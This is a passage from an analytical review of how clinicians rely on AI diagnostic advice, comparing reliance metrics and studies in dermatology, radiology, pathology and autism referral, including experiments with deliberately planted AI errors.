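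A warning to be more sceptical might reduce the loss from following the AI too often, but to reduce the loss from following it in the wrong cases, the clinician also needs to learn that it fails on blurred photographs. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test. They found that participants had followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Persuading participants to follow it less would therefore hardly have helped.

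Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so no explanation could have done much to help them beat the AI. Both experiments used online volunteers, and Guo and colleagues did not apply their method to clinicians.

### Forty-six physicians and an AI that cites its sources

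Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to compare these measures on real clinical data. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question with a language model and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after specialist training.

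A physician first answered each question alone. She then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed her own answer. The researchers told physicians to judge the passages independently of whether they thought CORA was right. The physicians received no feedback on any answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent across the 736 decisions. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. After receiving CORA's advice, they corrected 110 errors and made 23 new ones. RAIR was 110 of 171, or 64.3 per cent (95% confidence interval 56.9 to 71.4), and RSR was 31 of 48, or 64.6 per cent (51.0 to 78.4).

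Subtracting these figures gives the number of decisions in each of the eight possible combinations. The paper does not print the full breakdown.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Physician's final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
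| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

Only 17 of the 23 new errors occurred when CORA was wrong. In the other six, physicians abandoned a correct answer that CORA had confirmed, so those errors cannot count as over-reliance.

Physicians' final answers matched CORA's in at least 577 decisions, an agreement rate of at least 78 per cent. (The exact rate depends on how often both chose the same wrong answer.) But in 473 decisions, the physician and CORA had both been right before the physician saw any advice.

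Chanda and colleagues note that physicians with CORA's help did not do better than CORA alone. CORA was right in 473 + 171 = 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. If the physicians had copied its answer every time, they would have made 36 fewer errors.

Most of that gap comes from the 219 decisions in which either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first. The physicians got 141 of these right (110 + 31), or 64 per cent. They would have got 171 right, or 78 per cent, if they had always followed CORA, and 48 if they had never changed their answers.

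Chanda and colleagues place the physicians in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant" because their RAIR and RSR were both above 50 per cent. But the physicians' reliance was not appropriate by Schemmer and colleagues' overall test, because the physicians scored 82.6 per cent, below CORA's 87.5 per cent.

The similar values of RAIR and RSR also obscure a difference in the number of errors of each kind. Physicians rejected right advice at a rate of about 36 per cent and accepted wrong advice at a rate of about 35 per cent. But the AI was the one in the right far more often, so physicians made 61 errors by rejecting right advice and 17 by accepting wrong advice.

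A rough version of Guo and colleagues' split supports the same conclusion. It assumes that all 17 of the physicians' errors of acceptance consisted of adopting CORA's answer. On that assumption, physicians followed CORA in 127 of the 219 decisions (58 per cent). With perfect hindsight, they would have followed it in 171 (78 per cent) and got all 219 right. If they had followed it only 127 times, but always when it was right, they would have got 175 right. They actually got 141 right, so they lost 219 − 175 = 44 right answers by following CORA too seldom and 175 − 141 = 34 by following it in the wrong cases. This calculation pools all the physicians, whereas Guo and colleagues match each person's own reliance level. Perfect hindsight is also an upper limit that no physician could have reached.

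The physicians over-relied on the AI in 17 individual decisions, but as a group they followed it less often than would have been best. Reporting only one of these results to a hospital would be misleading.

#### What citations did to reliance

Physicians relied on CORA very differently depending on whether they judged that at least one citation supported its answer. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was initially right. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's counts.

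| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Right after seeing the advice | 40 of 75 (53%) | 101 of 144 (70%) |
| Right if they had always followed CORA | 50 of 75 (67%) | 121 of 144 (84%) |

Chanda and colleagues regard the fall in RSR from 92 to 34.8 per cent as a safety risk. They think a passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well founded even though it does not establish the answer. The adoption rates partly support this concern. When a citation looked supportive, physicians barely distinguished between right and wrong advice, adopting 77 per cent of the right advice and 65 per cent of the wrong. Without such a citation, they adopted 34 and 8 per cent respectively.

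But physicians had some reason to be guided by the citations. On 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time when a majority found a supportive citation and 65.8 per cent when they did not. Physicians' RSR was high without supportive citations, but in those cases they rejected CORA's right answer 33 times while preserving 23 right answers of their own. Even without supportive citations, CORA was right twice as often as the physicians who disagreed with it.

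The link between citations and reliance may not be causal. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already believed the answer may have rated its citations more favourably. The estimate for supported wrong answers is also based on only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17 to 53 per cent.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern in an experiment that gave different groups different explanations, which makes a causal effect more plausible. Explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only showed which features had mattered. They also led to an RSR between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent lower than no explanation did.

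### Judging by the outcome or by the information available

Researchers disagree about what would have made the physicians' reliance appropriate. Under the outcome definition, a person relies appropriately if she accepts advice that turns out to be right or rejects advice that turns out to be wrong, and only the outcome matters. Under the information definition, she relies appropriately if she makes the best choice given what she could know at the time. RAIR and RSR apply the outcome definition to cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, and Guo and colleagues' framework is a version of the information definition.

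The outcome definition is appealing in medicine because a patient whose doctor abandons a correct diagnosis suffers the same harm whether or not the decision was reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for also recording the doctor's first answer. They think it matters whether AI advice led the doctor into an error or the doctor would have made it anyway.

Under this measure, a sensible decision can still count as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that if the AI's errors are random, people should always rely on it when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse. They designed RAIR and RSR for cases where at least some errors follow a pattern that people can detect.

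Guo and colleagues also object that the outcome definition treats every error alike. A doctor who follows the AI when it is about as likely as she is to be right makes a much smaller mistake than one who follows it despite strong evidence that it is wrong. But if the advice proves wrong in both cases, the definition counts each as one instance of over-reliance.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives an example in which the outcome definition fails to separate good performance from bad. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 possible classes with an AI whose explanations always let them tell whether it is right. Both follow it only when it is right, so both score almost perfectly on reliance. But Avery's strategy leads to 82 per cent correct answers and Blake's to 55 per cent, because someone who rejects a wrong label still has to find the right one among 999 others. The paper recommends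 judging people's strategies instead, or dropping the term "appropriate reliance" and measuring overall performance.

#### When a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm

Cases where one kind of error is worse than the other are a harder test of both definitions. Suppose a dermatologist wants to biopsy a mole that she suspects is cancerous, but the AI classifies it as harmless. Suppose also that the AI is right in 90 per cent of such cases, and that a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

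Suppose an AI advises a clinician against biopsy for 100 patients, ten of whom have cancer, and a missed cancer is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Accepting the advice every time would miss ten cancers, which is as harmful as 200 unnecessary biopsies, while rejecting it would lead to only 90. She should therefore reject the advice every time, although it is usually right.

Under the outcome definition, 90 of her cases would count as under-reliance. Her RAIR would be 0 per cent and her RSR 100 per cent. If a hospital tried to raise her RAIR by training her to accept the AI's reassurance, more of her patients would die.

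On the information definition, her reliance is ideal. If p is the chance of cancer after she has considered both opinions, M the cost of a missed cancer and F the cost of an unnecessary biopsy, she should order the biopsy if:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

With M at 20 and F at 1, the threshold is about 4.8 per cent. If a better AI reduced the chance of cancer in such cases from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, she should start to accept its reassurance. Guo and colleagues' framework can include M and F because researchers choose the value of each possible outcome before they calculate the losses.

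Researchers who prefer the outcome definition could report cancers and harmless moles separately. Readers would then see that the dermatologist kept every correct suspicion of cancer and that all her errors were unnecessary biopsies. But they still could not tell from the separate rates whether finding ten cancers justified 90 biopsies.

The information definition is also hard to apply. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and a patient who fears surgery may judge this differently from a hospital that fears a lawsuit. Researchers also have to estimate how likely each answer was to be right in each kind of case, which is hard when no two patients are alike. Guo and colleagues suggest an upper estimate of the ideal score, which in effect allows hindsight, and a lower one, which groups similar cases together. In reanalysing three experiments, they relied mainly on the upper estimate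 and used the lower one to confirm their conclusions.

Their ideal decision-maker also knows how often the AI is right, which most doctors don't. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study received no feedback from which they could learn this. They followed CORA too rarely by the standard of someone who knew its record, but a physician who had never used it might reasonably have been more cautious.

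Finally, Guo and colleagues treat the doctor's first answer as fixed, and their ideal decision-maker can choose only between that answer and the AI's. A doctor who barely looked at the mole could therefore get a perfect score by deferring to the AI, even if a proper look would have shown her that the AI was wrong.

The outcome definition is therefore better for counting the harm that follows from wrong advice, and the information definition is better for deciding whether a doctor should follow the AI more or less often. That decision also depends on how bad each kind of error is, which most studies of clinicians leave out. Of the 33 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured performance, 26 used accuracy, which gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight.

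### How the study design can change the result

Asking doctors for their own answer before showing them AI advice may change how they use the advice. A doctor who has written down her own diagnosis has something to compare the advice with, and she may be reluctant to contradict herself. Studies that use this method could therefore find less over-reliance and more under-reliance than they would if the same doctors saw the advice first.

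There is little evidence on how large this effect is in clinicians. Only one study in Jackson and colleagues' review compared the two orders, and its participants performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. In one of the three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked online volunteers to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy between volunteers who saw the AI's prediction first and those who made their own first.

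Reconsidering a question may also improve an answer without any advice. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice, so they cannot rule out that some of the 110 corrections came from thinking again. The eight-way breakdown suggests that this effect was small, because no physician found the right answer in the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong. But those may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought.

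The physicians also had to judge every cited passage before they could give a final answer, and the researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences for them. In a busy clinic, a doctor might see that an answer has citations and never open them. The study measures how physicians rely on advice after reading the evidence, but it cannot show how often they would choose to read it.

Researchers studying over-reliance also need enough wrong advice, so many show people more errors than the AI would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues' AI judged 86 per cent of hotel reviews correctly, but they selected the 16 reviews for their study so that it was wrong on half. Twelve of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used simulated AI, whose advice the researchers controlled. Researchers testing over-reliance in doctors often plant errors this way.

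How often the AI is right in a study affects how much people should rely on it, as well as how much they do. Schemmer and colleagues describe a RAIR of about 30 per cent as severe under-reliance. But participants in that group were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own, and the AI was right on only half the reviews they saw, so on average they had nothing to gain by deferring to it. If the AI had been as accurate as usual, the same reluctance would have led to many avoidable errors.

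Frequent errors may also make people more suspicious. If so, an experiment with many planted errors will underestimate how readily doctors accept a rare error after months of good advice. Doctors could still accept fewer wrong recommendations in practice because they see fewer of them.

Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem by using CORA's own errors, but this made their estimate of RSR less precise. CORA was wrong in only 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's initial answer was right in just 48 of those. If CORA had been wrong 2 per cent of the time instead of 12.5, they would have needed about 4,600 decisions to observe as many errors. More accurate AI will make RSR harder to measure, while also making each remaining error harder for doctors to anticipate.

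Written cases and simulations also lack the consequences of clinical work. Of the 45 studies in the review, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings, and two took place in real clinics. A physician who answers 16 multiple-choice questions in half an hour cannot harm a patient and will not be asked to justify her answers. The correct answer is always among the options. If a patient's life depended on her decision, she might check the AI's advice more carefully, as people did in the maze experiments when a larger bonus was at stake, or she might check it less because other patients were waiting.

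Reliance is difficult to measure with the same formulas in real clinics because doctors do not usually record an opinion before they see the AI's, and the correct answer may become clear only months later or never. A hospital can easily count how often its doctors agree with the software, which may be one reason so many studies report agreement, even though it is the least informative measure.

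## Over-reliance on wrong advice among clinicians

Researchers usually measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice by deliberately giving them wrong advice on some cases. They then compare the clinicians' accuracy on those cases with their accuracy when they receive correct advice or none.

The measured harm from wrong advice depends on what a study compares it with. Suppose doctors diagnose 70 per cent of cases correctly alone, 85 per cent with right advice and 55 per cent with wrong advice. Accuracy with wrong advice is 30 percentage points lower than with right advice, but half of that gap is the improvement that right advice would have brought. Accuracy with wrong advice is 15 points lower than when doctors work alone, and only this smaller figure measures how much the AI's errors damage decisions the doctors would otherwise have got right.

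### Planted errors in mammograms and written cases

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. All the radiologists in this comparison worked with suggestions.

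Jabbour and colleagues (2023) compared wrong advice with none. They gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, along with predictions from a model that made systematic errors, such as diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients whatever their symptoms. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent without AI and about 11 percentage points lower with these predictions.

More recent trials use language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other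 half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

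These averages include the three cases on which both groups received the same good advice. If the errors affected only the altered cases, the adjusted difference on those was about 28 points. The effect on someone who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger, since only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap comes from the second group missing out on good advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up with ChatGPT-5.1, gave both groups flawed advice to test a remedy, so it can't isolate the harm done by wrong advice either.

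Filippo Pesapane and colleagues (2026) tested how radiologists respond to smaller AI errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists each read the same 200 mammograms, first alone and then, at least a month later, with AI. The researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice before deciding and followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 per cent). For the other half, they decided first, then changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9 per cent).

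The rate for readings where the advice came first may overstate its influence, because a radiologist who would have chosen the same wrong category alone still counts as following it, and neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. The rate for changed answers may be too low, because the 180 readings presumably include some where the radiologist's own answer was already wrong. The study also differed from real screening, since half the mammograms showed cancer and the software made far more errors than real software does. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers regard their result as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so in screening.

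### A small study of autism referrals

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues tested software that reads a child's records, underlines sentences that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, and suggests a conclusion. Eleven qualified clinicians and ten trainees each read four real cases, two of them with the software, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right in 62.5 per cent of decisions when the software's suggestion was right and in 40.0 per cent when it was wrong.

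The second percentage rests on ten decisions, of which four were right. Those ten decisions concerned only two children, named River and Obany in the study, and their records may simply have been harder to judge. The clinicians who worked without the software provide a check. They were right in 66.7 per cent of their decisions overall, which is slightly better than the clinicians who received right suggestions. On River's case, three of six were right without the software and two of six with its wrong suggestion, a difference of one person. (The researchers had also forgotten to delete a sentence from River's notes saying that he or she had autism, and most of the clinicians who saw the software's wrong suggestion still did not refer the child.)

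Leroy and colleagues stress that when the software was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions and qualified clinicians in four of six. They report that the effect of the software's correctness differed significantly with training (p = 0.031). But their test appears to treat every decision as independent, although each clinician made two with the software. If training made no difference, all four trainee decisions among the ten made with wrong suggestions would be wrong by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The study's results are compatible with either a large effect of wrong advice or no effect.

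### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Planted errors let researchers choose how often the AI fails, but the errors may not resemble real ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working model that made its own mistakes. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

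Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA. Direct sequencing requires about 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist judges a sample to be above this threshold when it is below, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent.

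The experts' estimates were more accurate on average with AI. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the AI did slightly more harm than good at the 25 per cent line, where the estimate determines whether the test will work. The experts crossed that line to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting an error in 29 and introducing one in 38.

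The researchers also measured anchoring, the influence of the AI's estimate on the expert's final one. In their statistical model, each extra percentage point in the AI's estimate was associated with an extra 0.44 points in the expert's final estimate, and each extra point in the expert's own earlier estimate was associated with an extra 0.55. They conclude that the AI influenced the experts almost as much as their own judgement did.

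This conclusion is probably too strong. Even if a pathologist ignored the AI and just looked at each image again, her second estimate would tend to be high when the AI's was high, because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. The AI's number would then predict hers without having influenced it. A group that estimated the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 arises in this way. Rosbach and colleagues report that the pull was weaker but persisted when the AI's advice was poor, so this shared dependence on the image probably doesn't explain all of it.

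### What share of decisions wrong advice spoils

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent (38 of 560) among pathologists, and Pesapane and colleagues report 36 per cent among radiologists. The pathologists may have resisted wrong advice better, but the two rates also have different denominators. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, while the radiologists' 180 readings include only those with wrong advice.

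*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists each read 658 cases twice, with and without AI, four weeks apart, producing 5,264 pairs of readings. Their tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue during surgery and identifying where a metastatic tumour had started. Accuracy was 83.2 per cent without AI and 91.7 per cent with it.

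In 12 of the 5,264 pairs, or about one in 440, the pathologist was right when she read the case alone but gave the AI's wrong answer when she had its advice. The AI was right in most of the cases, so this error could not occur in most of the pairs. Pathologists with AI advice gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93 readings. They had been right alone in 12 of those (13 per cent) and already wrong alone in the other 81.

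| Harmful changes as a share of | Share | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| All readings with AI | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) | How often the AI spoils a decision in this mix of cases |
| Readings that matched a wrong AI answer | 12 of 93 (13%) | How many of the shared errors were new |
| Readings where the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right alone | 12 of an unknown number | How often pathologists give in when they could have resisted |

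Only the last share measures susceptibility to wrong advice, and it cannot be calculated from the counts of 12, 81 and 93. The 12 times that pathologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one would be 5 per cent of such cases if they kept their answer in 228 others, but half if they kept it in only 12 others. The full comparison is possible in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, where the 17 harmful changes were 2 per cent of all decisions but 35 per cent of those in which the physician was right and the AI wrong.

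The 81 readings are harder to classify. Some of these pathologists may have accepted the AI's answer without much thought, and others may have made the same mistake again on their own. All 93 readings count as over-reliance if we look only at the final answer, but only 12 do if we count only the harm done by the AI. Even those 12 may include a few in which the pathologist changed their mind between the two sessions for other reasons.

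These shares are all correct, but they have different uses. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the first share and the number of errors the software corrects. In this trial the pathologists made about 437 errors with AI and 884 without, so the 12 harmful changes are few compared with the errors avoided. To judge what will happen when the software is used on an unfamiliar type of tumour and starts to fail more often, a hospital needs the last share.

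### When the evidence contradicts the AI

Many of these experiments don't show clinicians the correct answers until the end, if at all. In a hospital, doctors work with the same software for years and might learn from its mistakes when to overrule it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from results that contradict an AI.

Two experiments used 241 doctors recruited online, of whom 223 passed the attention checks and were included in the analysis. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug still under development and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group,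 from 0 to 100.

The AI's labels were meaningless because patients in both groups responded alike. The drug worked for both groups in Experiment 1 and for neither in Experiment 2. Vinas and colleagues treat the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
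| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Share of "high-sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low-sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "high-sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low-sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the doctors followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and still believed the labels after seeing 60 outcomes. In Experiment 1, the average doctor treated ten fewer patients in the "low-sensitivity" group than in the other group. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries.

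The doctors' own decisions made the AI's error harder to notice. Based on the averages in Experiment 1, a typical doctor would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high-sensitivity" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low-sensitivity" patients. This matched the AI's prediction, but it happened because the doctor had given the drug to more of the "high-sensitivity" patients. To discover that the labels were wrong, the doctor had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at a rate of about 70% in both groups (about 19 of 27 and 12 of 17).

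Even then, the evidence was fairly weak, because with so few patients, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A doctor who began with a good deal of trust in the AI could reasonably have kept some of it. Vinas and colleagues consider a related defence, that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no hint that the AI was unvalidated. The researchers reply that the doctors' ratings of the drug, at least, should have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

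Their reply is most convincing for Experiment 2. A typical doctor there saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, who recovered equally often, and still rated the drug at nearly 60 out of 100 on average. An error that large can't be due to chance, but it may not be due to the AI either. Vinas and colleagues point out that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The experiment had no group of doctors who treated patients without labels, and no group that received the same labels from a human source. In the researchers' earlier experiments, lay volunteers behaved in much the same way with labels that were not described as AI-generated. Physicians in Experiment 1 who thought the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than others.

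These results weaken the hope that working with a tool will teach doctors when it is wrong. The feedback was immediate, complete and free of distractions, which it rarely is in a clinic. Errors can also be harder to detect in real decisions than they were with the invented drug, because doctors who always follow the advice see few of the outcomes that could prove it wrong. For example, if software rates a patient's risk as low and the doctor sends her home without a test, nobody may ever find the disease that the test would have shown.

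However, one session with 60 patients gives doctors much less experience with the labels than years of practice would. The treatment figures are averages over the whole session, so they might not show whether some doctors began to doubt the labels near the end. In practice, doctors also learn things from colleagues, audits and returning patients that they would not notice from their own results. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors trained in research might do better because they would be more inclined to test the labels, but the study did not compare doctors with and without this training.

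### Who over-relies, and when

Clinicians may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort, or because they have too little confidence in their own judgement compared with the AI's. Both explanations have come up in the evidence so far, and differences between clinicians and between situations offer some clues about which one applies.

#### Experience

The studies that compare clinicians by experience agree that less experienced clinicians accept more wrong advice, and that experts are also vulnerable to it.

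| Study | Outcome when the advice was wrong | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Gave a wrong rating | 80% | 55% |
| Pesapane and colleagues, advice first | Followed the advice | 42% | 30% |
| Pesapane and colleagues, advice second | Abandoned a right answer | 38% | 28% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Made a wrong decision | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |

The agreement among the rows is more convincing than any single row. Pesapane and colleagues had only two radiologists at each level of experience, so one unusually cautious expert could have produced the difference. In the tumour-cell study, reliance was measured from 0 to 1 and was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience. It was therefore 0.18 lower for pathologists with more than 15 years of experience than for those with less than five, though only two participants were in the lowest category. Like the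 weight of advice, this measure counts movement towards good advice as well as bad.

Both explanations fit. An experienced radiologist can check a mammogram faster and is more likely to find the error, which makes checking more worthwhile. She also has better grounds for believing her own reading. The tumour-cell study by Rosbach and colleagues gives a little evidence that confidence is not the full explanation, because more experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI even after the analysis adjusted for reported confidence.

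#### Confidence

Few of these researchers measured clinicians' confidence before they saw the advice. Rosbach and colleagues did, by asking for a confidence rating with every unaided estimate. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI. The effect is small and at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050), though it is in the direction that the reminder experiments would suggest. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research from 1980 in which professionals who were more confident in a decision revised it less often.

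This supports the confidence explanation but doesn't rule out the effort explanation. A pathologist who is unsure of her own estimate may also expect little benefit from checking the AI's, because she doubts she could tell which is right by looking again. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to raise or lower clinicians' confidence without changing their ability, as Gilbert and colleagues did with volunteers in the circle task.

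Pathologists who felt surer of their AI-assisted estimates had moved further towards the AI, by 0.08 for each point of confidence. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident may lead people to depend on the AI more, but agreeing with the AI may equally make people feel confident. In either case, people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are wrong. In the autism study, clinicians were about as confident after a wrong suggestion (1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) as after a right one (1.31). Trainees were more confident with the software (1.15 on average) than without it (0.70), but they were no more accurate.

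#### Time pressure

Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown in the tumour-cell study (19 of 280 assessments in each condition). However, the countdown increased reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54 on the scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.017). The harmful changes were also larger under time pressure, with estimates in those cases wrong by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

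Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment outside medicine in which people depended on automation more when time was short, and another in which they depended on it less. The countdown in their own experiment may also be a poor imitation of time pressure in a hospital, where pathologists are rushed by the cases still waiting, not by a time limit on the current one.

The effort explanation predicts greater reliance under time pressure, because a few seconds of checking matter more when there are only ten. But the pathologists' unaided estimates were also less accurate when they were rushed. If they knew this, they had good reason to give the AI more weight, so lower confidence could also explain the greater reliance. Clinicians can over-rely on AI even without time pressure. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which should have been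 enough to question a recommendation.

#### Case difficulty

In the maze experiments, over-reliance was greater on harder puzzles when there was no explanation. None of the clinical studies here isolates the effect of difficulty by giving the same clinicians wrong advice on both easy and hard cases. Difficulty may also distort the studies' other comparisons, as it could in the autism study, where all the wrong suggestions concerned two children.

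In the lung-pathology study, 93 readings matched a wrong AI answer, and in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. People therefore often seem to misread the same cases as the software, which leaves nobody to catch the error. An experiment that plants AI errors in randomly chosen cases will include many that clinicians find easy, so it may overstate how many of a real system's mistakes they would catch.

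Difficulty could increase over-reliance because hard cases usually take more effort to check or because they make clinicians less confident in their own judgment. Some cases have only one of these features. A doctor may have no idea what dose of a rare drug to give but be able to check the AI's answer in a reference book in a few seconds. If she accepts a wrong dose without looking, the effort of checking is a poor explanation. Conversely, a radiologist may be fairly sure of her first impression of a faint shadow on a scan but need a second scan to confirm it.

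## Under-reliance on good advice

Clinicians reject correct advice as well as accepting wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, rejecting correct advice was the bigger problem, because the AI was usually right.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to show how likely they thought each condition was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, and for some patients they also saw the clinical history, the AI's predicted probabilities, or both.

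Sixty-eight of the radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how a prediction changed each radiologist's estimate. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and the radiologists knew that it used only the image. They had also read how it compared with other radiologists and looked at 50 examples of its output. Only 16 per cent of those who answered a closing survey thought it was inaccurate.

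Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to judge every case and treated their average opinion as the truth. The main results cover two broad conditions: clouding of the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet radiologists who saw its predictions were no more accurate on average than those who didn't. Their estimates did move towards the AI's, narrowing the average gap by 18 per cent, and they took about 4 per cent longer per patient. Access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced radiologists' average error by 4 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that someone who perfectly combined a radiologist's judgement with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the participants.

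The average includes both gains and losses. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, and made them worse when it was intermediate.

### Too little weight, and counting the same evidence twice

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Their model uses odds, so that a probability of 75 per cent becomes odds of 3 to 1:

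log odds with AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log odds without AI

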